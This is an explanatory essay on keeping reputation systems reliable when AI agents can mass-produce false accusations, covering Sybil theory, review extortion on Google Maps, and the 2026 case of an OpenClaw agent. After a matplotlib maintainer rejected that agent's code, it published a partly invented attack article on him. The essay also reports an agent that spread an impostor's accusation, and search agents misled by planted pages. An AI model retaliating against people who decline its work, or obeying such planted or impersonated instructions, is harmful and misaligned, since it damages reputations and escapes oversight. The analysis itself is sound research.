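# Keeping online reputation systems reliable when AI agents can mass-produce accusations

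## How online reputation works and what cheap accusations change

A reputation system collects judgements about people, firms or accounts, combines them and shows the result to others. In *Reputation Systems* (2000), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues explained why strangers on the internet need one. A buyer who will never deal with a seller again cannot punish a bad sale, so the seller has little reason to behave well. If later buyers can see that buyer's opinion, the seller risks losing future sales.

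Most online reputation systems take one of three forms. The most familiar is the rating average. Amazon shows the mean of scores from one to five, while eBay in its early years kept a running total of +1, 0 and −1. In a web of trust, users state which other users they vouch for, and software works out how far trust extends along those links. Users of PGP, an encryption program, confirm one another's keys this way, and some networks also accept marks of distrust. The third form is the moderation queue, in which users report a post or an account and a moderator or a program decides what to do about it. A queue leads to a removal or a suspension instead of a score, but it also relies on negative claims from people the platform mostly does not know. Here, "accusation" means any of these claims, whether it arrives as a one-star review, an abuse report, a legal complaint, a published article or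 a distrust mark.

A flood of false accusations affects each form of reputation system differently. Ten one-star ratings lower the average of a shop with 40 ratings from 4.6 to 3.9, while a shop with the same average and 4,000 ratings would need a thousand of them to drop as far. In a web of trust, the number of accusers can matter less than who vouches for them. In a moderation queue, every false report takes time that moderators could spend on true ones.

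Online reputation systems worked reasonably well, although Resnick and colleagues thought that in theory they shouldn't, because nobody pays people to leave feedback, criticism invites retaliation, and sellers have a strong incentive to cheat. Buyers on eBay usually tried to settle a dispute in private first, and fear of a retaliatory rating kept others quiet, so only really bad sellers drew public complaints. Many moderately bad sellers escaped, but a complaint that did appear was evidence of a serious problem with the seller.

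### Four kinds of manipulation

Sybil identities are accounts that look independent but belong to one party. For example, a restaurant owner might register fifteen email addresses and sign up to a review site as fifteen diners. Using these accounts to give the owner's own restaurant five stars is called ballot stuffing, and using them to give a competitor one star is called bad-mouthing.

Whitewashing means dropping an account with a bad record and starting again under a new one. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) retells the case of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win the sympathy of an online support group. After the group found her out, she moved on to others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which also expelled her. At last report, she was telling another group that she had AIDS.

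### Why a network cannot count its own members

All four tricks depend on accounts being easy to create, so the obvious defence is to ensure that every account belongs to a different person. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) how hard this is when no central authority verifies identities.

The proof concerns a network in which computers learn about each other only through messages. Correct computers follow the rules, while faulty ones may do anything their resources allow. Douceur assumed conditions that favor the defenders, in which every message arrives and standard cryptography prevents anyone from forging another's identity. The difficulty is telling whether two identities belong to two different machines. A computer can learn about strangers from a trusted agency, its own tests, or reports from others it has already accepted, but only the last two are available without the agency.

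A test can show that two parties are distinct only if it requires something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs to solve one. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ρ participants. If the test must be easy enough for an old phone to pass, somebody with the computing power of ten thousand old phones can get ten thousand identities. If the tests do not all happen at the same moment, the number of identities has no limit, because the attacker can pass one test and then use the same machine to pass the next.

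Vouching does not fix this. Suppose a computer accepts any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch. Attackers who hold *q* accepted identities can then vouch for as many false ones as they like. If honest participants check newcomers at different times, even one weak attacker can show a different identity to each group of *q* participants, who then vouch for it. With 10,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, the attacker can get 1,000 false identities accepted.

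Without a central authority, a network can keep Sybil identities out only if all participants have nearly the same resources, they all test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of attackers in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

Douceur's proof allows for defenses that rely on a central authority, even an implicit one. In one of his examples, systems that identify machines by network address rely on the body that assigns the addresses. A website that asks for a phone number similarly relies on the phone companies. The proof also allows defenses that make the attack require more resources, or that compute trust outward from a few chosen accounts. A later theorem against formulas that treat all accounts alike does not apply to this last method.

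Douceur opened the paper by quoting the researcher Judith Donath, who wrote that some claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". For people, time and energy worked as a rough resource test. People who wrote reviews by hand had about the same number of hours in the day, so the first condition, near-equal resources, nearly held except against those who could pay for helpers. It does not hold against someone running AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own.

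### What cheap names cost newcomers

A community that cannot stop people from taking new names can still make a new name worth less than an old one. Friedman and Resnick worked out what the community loses by doing this. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. Two cheats earn nothing. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves permanently and new players take their places. Everybody can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a new player from an old one with a new name.

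If players can't change their names, cooperation is easy to sustain because they can cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. If they can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The players could threaten to end all cooperation for good after a single act of cheating, but one slip or one malicious player would then ruin it for everybody. A rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues" avoids this problem. Newcomers cooperate with veterans, who sometimes cheat them. A veteran who breaks the rules has to start again as a newcomer, and that prospect deters most cheating. In real life, newcomers are usually treated less harshly. An eBay seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but send them to a veteran at once.

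The average payoff per round under this rule is

1 − α / (2 − α),

where full cooperation would give 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the community loses about 5% of what it could have had. If a fifth leave, it loses about 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population, where people occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better.

They considered two solutions. One is an entry fee, which lets a community trust newcomers because each new name costs money. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat also keeps out poor people who would have behaved well. The other is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary gives each person exactly one pseudonym for a given community, using a cryptographic signature that prevents the intermediary from seeing who received which pseudonym. This restores full cooperation but also brings back the central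 authority, since somebody has to check that a person has not asked before.

The model simplifies by assuming that the public history is always true, which matters a great deal for accusations. Friedman and Resnick leave the reliability of players' reports about each other outside the scope of their paper.

### Why accusations are harder than praise

On real platforms, the history is mostly what people report, so a community that distrusts newcomers has to decide whether to distrust their reports too. That decision is fairly easy for praise. If a site ignores five-star reviews from accounts less than a month old, a good shop gets its stars somewhat later, from established customers. The delay hurts new shops, but not badly.

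Applying the same rule to complaints silences people who have just been cheated. Somebody who has lost money to a fake shop may well open an account just to report it. That account looks exactly like a Sybil identity because it is new, has no contacts, and has posted only a one-star review. A dishonest seller who knows the rule can also choose victims whose complaints will be discounted. Under "paying your dues", a veteran who cheats a newcomer when the rule calls for it even keeps a clean record.

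Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009) point out in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that a system that refuses all negative judgements is immune to bad-mouthing, but leaves honest users no way to warn others about accounts that falsely promote themselves. For systems that do accept complaints, they describe a trade-off in how much weight to give each one. Giving complaints more weight lowers a real cheat's reputation sooner, but also lets a group of slanderers damage an innocent target's reputation faster. They add that if the slanderers behave well towards everyone else, it may be difficult to tell their campaign from criticism that the target deserves.

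False accusations also do more damage than false praise does good. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, cites eBay field data showing that a seller's first negative rating led to a sharp drop in sales, and that further negative ratings then arrived markedly faster. Even the threat of a bad rating can do harm, and Resnick and colleagues listed this kind of blackmail among the problems of reputation systems. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, found that readers tend to be sceptical of positive product reviews and are especially prone to misjudge fake negative ones.

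### What one complaint is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a single complaint should change a reader's mind. The numbers that follow are only illustrative. Suppose that 5% of the sellers in a market are guilty of cheating. A guilty seller draws an honest complaint with probability 0.30, since most victims do not bother or do not dare. An innocent seller draws one with probability 0.01, perhaps because a parcel got lost. Then

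P(guilty | complaint) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.61.

One complaint raises the chance of guilt from 5% to about 61%.

Now let false complaints hit any seller, guilty or innocent, with probability 0.20. A guilty seller escapes both kinds of complaint with probability 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, and so draws at least one with probability 0.44. For an innocent seller the figure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.208. A reader who sees a complaint and cannot tell which kind it is gets

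P(guilty | complaint) = (0.05 × 0.44) / (0.05 × 0.44 + 0.95 × 0.208) ≈ 0.10.

In a market of 1,000 sellers, a moderator used to have about 25 accused sellers to look into, 15 of them guilty. Now that AI agents can mass-produce accusations, the moderator has about 220, of whom 22 are guilty. An honest victim may have written exactly the same words in both cases.

Nearly all of the loss comes from false complaints against innocent sellers. Complaints were informative because innocent sellers rarely drew them, so even a few false ones make complaints much less informative. If false complaints hit only 1% of sellers, the 61% falls to 45%.

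More complaints help if they come from separate people. Each one multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of the two probabilities. That ratio was 30 before the flood (0.30 / 0.01) and is about 2.1 after it (0.44 / 0.208). If five people who don't know of each other complain, the chance of guilt rises back to about 69%.

Five complaints from one attacker are no stronger evidence than one. Once the attacker has decided to strike, the other four will come whether or not the seller is guilty, so they multiply the odds of guilt by 1 and the chance stays at 10%. The same is true of the other 999 if the attacker sends a thousand. A system that treats the copies as independent reports would wrongly put the chance at 99% after only ten.

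### What AI agents make cheap, and what they do not

The arithmetic only helps a platform that can tell how many separate sources it has, and agents make this harder. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that a crowd judges better than experts only if its members judge independently. Platforms have usually caught coordinated accounts because the accounts behaved too much alike, for example by posting the same text at the same times. Schroeder and colleagues describe groups of agents that vary their tone and content while working towards one goal. They expect a single operator to be able to run thousands of such personas. Each persona can keep its own memory and identity for months, stay active around the clock and adjust to the target's replies. They acknowledge that part of this is projection, but it only requires agents to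 write, remember and respond.

In experiments by Meng and colleagues, people told real product reviews from AI-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Language models did no better and tended to classify reviews as real. Earlier work cited in the paper suggests that detectors trained for this task can do well, but that detectors may fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

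*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) provides some evidence from job markets of what happens when writing no longer takes effort. On Freelancer.com, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with customised applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. In a simulation of a market where written applications carry no information, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. A long, specific complaint probably used to work much like a customised application, because the trouble someone had taken to write it was itself a small piece of evidence.

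In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that after an AI tool for writing cover letters arrived on a large online labour platform, the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback weakened by 52%. Employers turned to workers' past jobs instead. Reputation systems can also use other evidence, because some of what an accuser can show is still hard to fake.

Elapsed time is hard to fake. An agent can write a year's worth of posts in an afternoon, but it cannot make a new account a year old. Time also limits how fast a person can plausibly act. Prost notes that people read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so an assessment of a 7,000-word paper submitted five minutes after the reviewer first opened it cannot come from reading it. These limits apply to each account, however, so an attacker with a thousand accounts can do a thousand times as much. Agents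 can also let many accounts age at once, and old accounts are for sale. Time is therefore a good defence, but a weaker one against attackers who plan ahead.

Requiring proof of purchase protects better against false accusations than against false praise. If only customers can review a shop, an attacker who wants to leave fifty bad reviews has to buy from it fifty times, and the shop keeps the money unless the attacker gets refunds. A shop that buys from itself to post good reviews loses little beyond fees. Proof of purchase doesn't help people whose complaints don't arise from a purchase, such as neighbours or former employees.

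Many trust networks are built on the assumption that an attacker can get only a few honest users to vouch for false accounts, because real relationships have so far been slow to build. This slowness looks like the least secure of the obstacles that agents leave in place for attackers. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to settle into communities over long periods and win followers there, and a user may well vouch for a persona that has been friendly for a year.

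Identity verification plays the role of the central authority in Douceur's proof. An attacker cannot get a second passport by writing better, but identity checks also burden honest accusers. Friedman and Resnick gave the example of online support forums for people with AIDS, whose members could not take part if people they knew in real life might find out. An employee with a complaint about a manager has a similar reason to stay anonymous.

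## An AI agent's attack on a named software maintainer, February 2026

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and people download it around 130 million times a month. By early 2026 the volunteers were receiving so many poor AI-generated contributions that they made a new rule. Every contribution needed a human contact who could take responsibility for it, according to *The bot that bit back* (2026), an essay from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. In February a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh applied this rule to an AI agent, which then published an article attacking him.

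### From rejected code to a published accusation

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and goals and leave it to work online with little supervision. On GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, it proposed a change that cut the running time of one small operation by 36%. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh explains that he had found this improvement himself and set it aside as an exercise for beginners. Writing it up had taken him longer than making the change would have. He closed the agent's proposal because the exercise was for humans.

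The agent went from submitting the code to attacking Shambaugh in public within two hours, according to its own account in Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026). It looked through his past contributions and wrote an article of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The article mainly accused him of hypocrisy, since matplotlib had accepted a 25% improvement from him and refused a 36% one from the agent. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the article also claimed he felt threatened and wanted to "protect his little fiefdom". The agent then linked to the article under the closed proposal and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder." Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a short post named after Shambaugh's, reproduces the comment.

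Some of the article was invented, but the charge of hypocrisy rested largely on real facts with the context missing, so a fact-checker could have removed the false parts without removing the charge. The article did not explain why the task was reserved for beginners. The maintainers also decided later that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to accept from anyone. Shambaugh called the article defamatory on his blog, but a month later, in an interview with Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said he did not think it was libellous. He said that the untrue parts did him no serious harm, and that some of the damaging claims were accurate but would reflect badly on him only if he had turned away a human contributor.

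Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing a reply on his blog, hoping to publish his version before the agent's version spread. The agent soon published an apology, but its article stayed online and the agent kept offering code to other projects.

On the Friday of that week, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the attack that quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that one of the story's two reporters said they had been ill and in a hurry, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for the blog itself. Ars withdrew the story the same day, and its editor-in-chief later published an apology. Some people took the withdrawal to mean that the attack itself was in doubt.

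Shambaugh nevertheless considered the Ars episode an example of reputation working. Ars has a name and regular readers, its statement drew more than 1,300 comments, and a specific reporter took the blame. Shambaugh could find nothing comparable to put pressure on in the agent's case.

### How far a human directed the agent

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared. The operator wrote that the agent was a "social experiment" meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to blog often about its work and usually answered its questions with a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported that people disliked the article, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator denied ordering the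 attack or reading the article beforehand, but also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably omitting a "not".

The operator also released the agent's "soul document", the file that sets its personality. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

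Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5%. His best evidence is the activity log, which shows that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and that the article appeared eight hours in. No one person could have steered it throughout, but someone could still have sent a single message during the hour or two that mattered. 404 Media saw no way to tell from public information whether the agent had acted alone. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but also that an operator could easily order it. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so the records that might settle the question are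 probably gone.

Whether the operator ordered the attack or was careless made little difference to Shambaugh, since in either case a researched personal attack had become easy to produce. The distinction does matter for preventing another attack. A penalty might stop an operator from ordering one, but a careless operator first needs a reason to watch what the agent does.

### The checks that were missing

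Matplotlib's maintainers reviewed the agent's code before it could affect the library, but nobody reviewed the article. The agent published it through GitHub Pages, a service that turns an account's files into a website, which required only the account it already had. Some open-source projects have adopted tools that let trusted members vouch for newcomers, but these control who may contribute to a project, not what a rejected contributor publishes elsewhere.

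No moderator reviewed the article before it was published. Readers who followed a link to the accusation did not see Shambaugh's reply, which was on another website. The agent had no customers or employer to disappoint, and it had not staked any reputation on the accusation being true.

People may have been more likely to believe the accusation when they saw it without Shambaugh's reply. A few days after the attack, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's article, and less often where people had read his post or the full discussion on GitHub. The estimate is weak evidence because Shambaugh was the target, he did not say how many comments he had read or where, and people who comment may differ from people who only read. The people who shared the article may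 also have already agreed with it.

An actual count from GitHub is far less favourable to the agent. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, records 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down for the comment in which the agent linked its article, so fewer than 3% of those votes were favourable. Those voters could read Shambaugh's reasons on the same page, but many were presumably programmers who sympathised with a maintainer. The two figures are consistent with the idea that a reply beside an accusation weakens it, but the groups are too different for the figures to establish this.

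### When the reader is an AI system

Shambaugh also worried that an employer's AI screening tool might find the article and flag him as a "prejudiced hypocrite". When he asked several chatbots to research the affair, their safety filters often ended the conversation, which he attributed to self-regulation by the AI companies. Two readers of his blog suggested instead that visitors had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Claude models refuse to continue. Either way, the refusals don't show whether the chatbots would have treated the accusation as true.

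In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested whether AI systems would repeat an unsupported claim about himself. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he describes posting an article on his little-visited personal website about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, supposedly based on a contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the claim. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* found that both had stopped after he reported the trick, and that Google now described the episode as misinformation. AI systems might treat an accusation with more care, since Germain's claim was harmless and flattering and nobody else had written on the subject. But most private people also have little written about them, and few can use BBC coverage to correct a falsehood.

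*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test, though one involving products and services instead of people. The researchers gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, inserted false pages into real search results, and counted how often each model recommended what the false pages promoted. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. A single page posing as an institution succeeded 14% of the time on average. Three pages posing as an institution, a news site and a forum succeeded 25% of the time, and 37% when they also cited one another.

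Repeating the same source made no difference, but adding sources that looked different did. This is a problem for accusations because an attacker with AI agents can easily make many complaints look unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not fooled by any false page, but it also rejected OpenClaw, a real product, in eight of ten cases where the researchers had planted nothing. A model that is equally sceptical of accusations might ignore a true warning from a single victim.

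AI systems handle false stories more easily when many people have already examined them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well against falsehoods spread by states. Fact-checkers have often written about such stories, so a chatbot that searches the web can find the rebuttal, but someone who has just been accused for the first time has no rebuttal online yet.

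Some AI systems also pass accusations on. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher impersonated an agent's owner, invented an emergency involving serious misconduct by a named man, and told the agent to spread the news. The agent e-mailed its entire contact list and others. It also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because its account was suspended. This was a single case and the agent had an explicit order, so although it shows that an agent can spread an accusation, it doesn't show how often agents would do so.

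### Can reputation discipline an agent?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that it cannot. They describe reputation as a loop in which people observe someone's behaviour, attach the record to a name, and then trust or avoid that name, which changes how its owner behaves next. The loop depends on eight conditions. Whoever is being rated must keep the same identity, behave consistently, deal with the same people again, and be unable to get a new identity easily. Both that party and the community must remember what happened. Others must be able to see the behaviour, penalties must hurt, and onlookers must learn from them.

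Humans roughly meet these conditions because each of us has one body that lasts and can suffer. An AI agent is an assembly of a model, instructions, memory and tools, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the agent's name. Editing a text file can change its personality. Punishment does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the agent can retain a lesson only in notes that the operator can delete. If a name gets a bad record, an identical agent can start under a new name within seconds. Hu and colleagues think a good record is dangerous because users will keep relying on a name after the agent behind it has changed.

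They would rather constrain agents in advance. A cryptographic link would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, so any change to its parts would reset its reputation. Software would monitor the agent and restrict or stop it as soon as it departed from its declared behaviour. They admit open questions remain about each measure.

Much of the argument is weaker if the operator bears the penalty. An operator has one body, remembers being fined, and can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. Hu and colleagues explain corporate reputation in the same way, since companies have no bodies but their shareholders can lose money and their executives can go to prison. An operator who is held responsible for an agent also has a reason to keep it predictable.

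Hu and colleagues accept that penalising operators works while they can be identified, as they can for today's commercial services. They expect it to fail as agents delegate work to other agents and the human at the top of the chain takes the blame for actions they barely understood or controlled. Eventually, some agents may have no human operator, because other agents created them or their owners abandoned them.

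Rathbun, the AI agent, had an operator who could have stopped it at any time, but nobody else could identify that person. The operator eventually came forward after public anger and shut Rathbun down at Shambaugh's request. But the operator lost only an experiment and could start another the next day. The main problem was that nothing linked the account to a person. Friedman and Resnick described this problem of "cheap pseudonyms" in 2001.

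Holding operators responsible also has drawbacks. The owner of the agent in *Agents of Chaos* would have been responsible for e-mails that an impostor told the agent to send. Malicious operators will also try harder than careless ones to stay hidden. If platforms ignored every accusation that couldn't be traced to an identifiable person, they would also silence honest accusers who need to stay anonymous.

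### Defamation law and an unknown operator

Defamation law offers one way to hold an operator liable. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026), who practise in Canada, describe the law there in *When AI Speaks for Itself*. A claimant must show that the words referred to them, would lower their reputation in the eyes of a reasonable person, and reached at least one other person. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent, which helps when an operator never read the article. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. But a court might find that the operator assisted publication by giving the agent its role and goals, or by leaving out safeguards. On that reasoning, "you respond, dont ask me" could count against Rathbun's operator.

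The closest precedent they cite is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024 for wrong information its chatbot gave. That case concerned negligent misrepresentation, and the chatbot's operator was known. HIIG suggests that when no human decided what an agent would write, it might be better for the law to hold someone responsible for running a system capable of such harm than for the particular statement.

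Both approaches need a defendant, and Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an e-mail address, then another to Google, and perhaps more. Reingold and colleagues say that companies which develop or host AI tools may also face claims. Such claims would be difficult here, because OpenClaw is open source and the operator had spread the agent's work over several companies' models. Shambaugh was more concerned about speed. He said courts developed for a world in which one offender has a handful of targets, and that a case lasting a couple of years is too slow when one person can command teams of agents.

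## One-star attacks and extortion on Google Maps

A small business under attack from false one-star reviews cannot wait years for a court to rule. Many customers look first at its average star rating on Google Maps, and a few dozen false reviews can lower that rating within hours. Google removes hundreds of millions of reviews a year to keep these averages accurate. Some of the false reviews come from rival businesses, and others come from extortionists who demand payment to take them down.

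### How a star average responds

If a business has *n* reviews with an average of *a*, and an attacker adds *k* one-star reviews, the new average is

(*n* × *a* + *k*) / (*n* + *k*).

A business with 400 reviews averaging 4.5 stars falls to 3.8 after 100 false one-star reviews and to 2.75 after 400. The number of stars lost is the share of all reviews that are false, multiplied by the difference between the starting average and one. After 100 false reviews, the share is 100 out of 500, so the business loses 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 stars.

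One hundred false five-star reviews would lift the same business only from 4.5 to 4.6. A false one-star review moves the average seven times as far as a false five-star one, because it is 3.5 stars from the average rather than 0.5. Most businesses are similarly vulnerable because most ratings are high. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) analysed 13.8 million reviews from the review site Trustpilot and found a mean of 4.18, with 72% of reviews giving five stars. At that average, a false one-star review still moves the rating about four times as far as a false five-star one.

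Recovery is slow for the same reason. The business that fell from 4.5 to 3.8 needs 700 five-star reviews to return to 4.5. If its next 400 customers rate it as the first 400 did, its rating rises only to 4.1.

A site could instead display the median, which is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. If 300 of the 400 reviews gave five stars, the median would stay at five until about 200 false one-star reviews were added. But a shop that cheated every fourth customer and delighted the rest would also have a median of five. The average is easy to attack because a minority of reviews can move it, but this also lets it reflect the complaints of cheated customers, who are usually a minority.

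### The extortion scheme

This kind of extortion is older than today's AI agents. In *Scammers Are Leaving One-Star Google Reviews to Extort Restaurants*, Bienasz (2022) reports that Amy Babic, who ran a restaurant in New York, noticed a one-star review with no text from someone who was not in the restaurant's payment system. More followed over the next few days, and then someone emailed asking for Google Play gift cards in return for taking them down.

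By 2025, some of the false reviews contained detailed stories. In one, a supposed customer of Nick Betourney's moving company in Georgia claimed to have watched the movers smash a box on the ground on purpose. The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that AI tools let scammers produce realistic reviews on an enormous scale. Nobody established who or what wrote the ones about Betourney, though.

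Some extortionists post reviews before demanding money, while others start with a warning. Natalia Piper, a building contractor in Los Angeles, had already paid $150 to someone with a Bangladeshi number to remove negative reviews when she got a WhatsApp message from a Pakistani number that read "Got an order to post 20 reviews." She paid another $100, but ten new negative reviews appeared a few weeks later. Before Google removed them, her rating fell from 5.0 to 3.6, which means that about 35% of the reviews then on her page were false.

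Paying did not help Piper, and there is little reason to expect it would. Extortionists who can take a new name whenever they like have no reputation for keeping their word, and a victim who pays has shown that threats work. Piper eventually stopped the messages by removing her mobile number from her business pages.

The person who threatened Betourney's company told the New York Times that 20 reviews cost $100. The person denied extorting anyone, saying that clients order the reviews and that the businesses hear about it beforehand in case they would rather pay. At $5 a review, lowering the rating of a business with 400 reviews from 4.5 to 3.8 stars would cost $500. Since an AI model can write the text for almost nothing, most of that price presumably covers the accounts and the work of posting from them.

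An attacker needs fewer fake reviews to lower the rating of a business that has fewer reviews. In the autumn of 2025, someone calling himself Alexander attacked at least eight restaurants in Philadelphia and asked for $250 to undo the damage. One of them, Provenance, dropped from 4.8 to 3.9 in several hours after more than three dozen one-star reviews, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google removes fake ratings from scammed restaurants, and the owners breathe easier* (2025). By the formula, a drop that large from that many reviews implies that the restaurant had roughly 120 genuine reviews.

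Nobody knows how common this kind of extortion is. Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who runs the watchdog Fake Review Watch, identified more than 150 targeted businesses worldwide. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a company tracking fake reviews linked 6,769 Google reviews to extortion over a few months. On Google's help forum, a volunteer expert counted 49 extortion complaints in 2024 and more than twice as many in the first nine months of 2025. That increase may partly reflect that owners learned from press coverage what to call their experience.

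Review histories can help identify extortionists' accounts. One account that attacked Piper had also reviewed more than 30 other businesses, including a drywall company in Washington State and a locksmith in Switzerland, and a real customer is unlikely to have hired both. Google can see such a pattern, but a victim often cannot, because Google lets reviewers hide their history from the public. An attacker could avoid the pattern by giving each account a plausible history of local reviews, which AI agents make easier. Each account could then be used in fewer attacks, so the attacker would need more accounts.

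### Google's response and what it costs honest reviewers

Until late 2025, an owner could flag false reviews one at a time and wait. The Philadelphia restaurants did this, but the fake reviews stayed up for more than five days. Google removed them hours after the Inquirer published an article about the scam. A moving company in Illinois received about three dozen one-star reviews in four hours and waited four days after they were flagged.

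In November 2025 Google introduced a form for reporting review extortion (The Hacker News, 2025). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Negative Review Extortion Scams Reporting Form Seems To Work* (2025) relays one user's account of using it to get all the fake reviews removed. Google's *Report negative review extortion scams on your Business Profile* tells owners not to engage with the extortionist but also to supply screenshots of the demand. An owner who ignores a message asking them to get in touch may therefore never receive a demand to screenshot. The form also accepts only cases in which someone has asked for money or favours. A business whose competitor only wants to lower its rating will receive no such demand, so it still has to flag the reviews one by one.

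Google announced a more automatic response in April 2026. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) explains that improved screening looks for the patterns of these scams and stops suspicious reviews before publication. If a sudden spike still gets through, Google removes the fake reviews, pauses new ones on that profile, alerts the owner, and displays a banner that tells customers why they cannot post.

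Of these measures, the pause does the most against extortion. An extortionist threatens to post more false reviews unless the business pays, and nobody can post reviews while the profile is closed. But the pause may only postpone the attack. Google removed the false reviews of Betourney's company soon after he reported them, and five more appeared the next day. Spike detection also works less well against an attacker who posts slowly, although this delays the payment and gives Google more time to connect the accounts. Google announced the measures while it was still rolling them out, so it had no results to report.

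Google had used pauses before. *How Google Maps protects against fake content* (Wichiencharoen, 2023) describes a spike of one-star reviews at a bar in Missouri. Google switched off ratings for the bar, then removed the reviews that broke its rules and investigated the accounts. *How machine learning keeps contributed content helpful* (Pritchett, 2024) reports that more than 123,000 businesses received some kind of temporary protection in 2023.

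A pause stops honest reviewers along with the attacker. Suppose a restaurant normally gets ten reviews a week, one of them a complaint, and Google blocks new reviews for two weeks. Twenty people cannot post, including two with complaints. Some will return later, but a person who wanted to report food poisoning may not bother once reviews reopen. Samantaray does not say how long a pause lasts or whether Google invites these people to try again.

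A pause does much more harm when the spike is genuine. A travel agency that fails while holding its customers' deposits will also get a hundred one-star reviews in three days, many from people who opened an account to post one. This looks like an attack from outside, and if Google's system treats it as one, it stops the victims from posting reviews while the agency may still be taking bookings. The banner also suggests to new customers that the agency is the victim. A business that expects bad news about itself would therefore have good reason to welcome a pause.

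Google could reduce this harm by accepting reviews during an attack but publishing them only after checking them. Honest reviews would then be delayed rather than blocked. Customers who book with the travel agency in the meantime would still not see those reviews, so Google would have to check them quickly.

Some restrictions on contributions are permanent. Wichiencharoen explains that Google may limit or block contributions to police stations, prisons and other places where people have no choice about going, if it has found past contributions consistently unhelpful, harmful or off-topic. This prevents a lot of abuse, but it also deprives people of a way to complain about bad treatment when they cannot go elsewhere.

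### The removal counts

Google reported that it blocked or removed over 115 million reviews for breaking its rules in 2022. Its published totals for later years were more than 170 million in 2023 (Pritchett), more than 240 million in 2024 (Leader, 2025, *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy*) and more than 292 million in 2025 (Samantaray). Trustpilot, which collects reviews of companies, removed 4.5 million in 2024 and 7.8 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

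| Year | Google: blocked or removed | Google: published | Trustpilot: removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 115 million | | |
| 2023 | 170 million | | |
| 2024 | 240 million | 999 million | 4.5 million |
| 2025 | 292 million | over 1 billion | 7.8 million |

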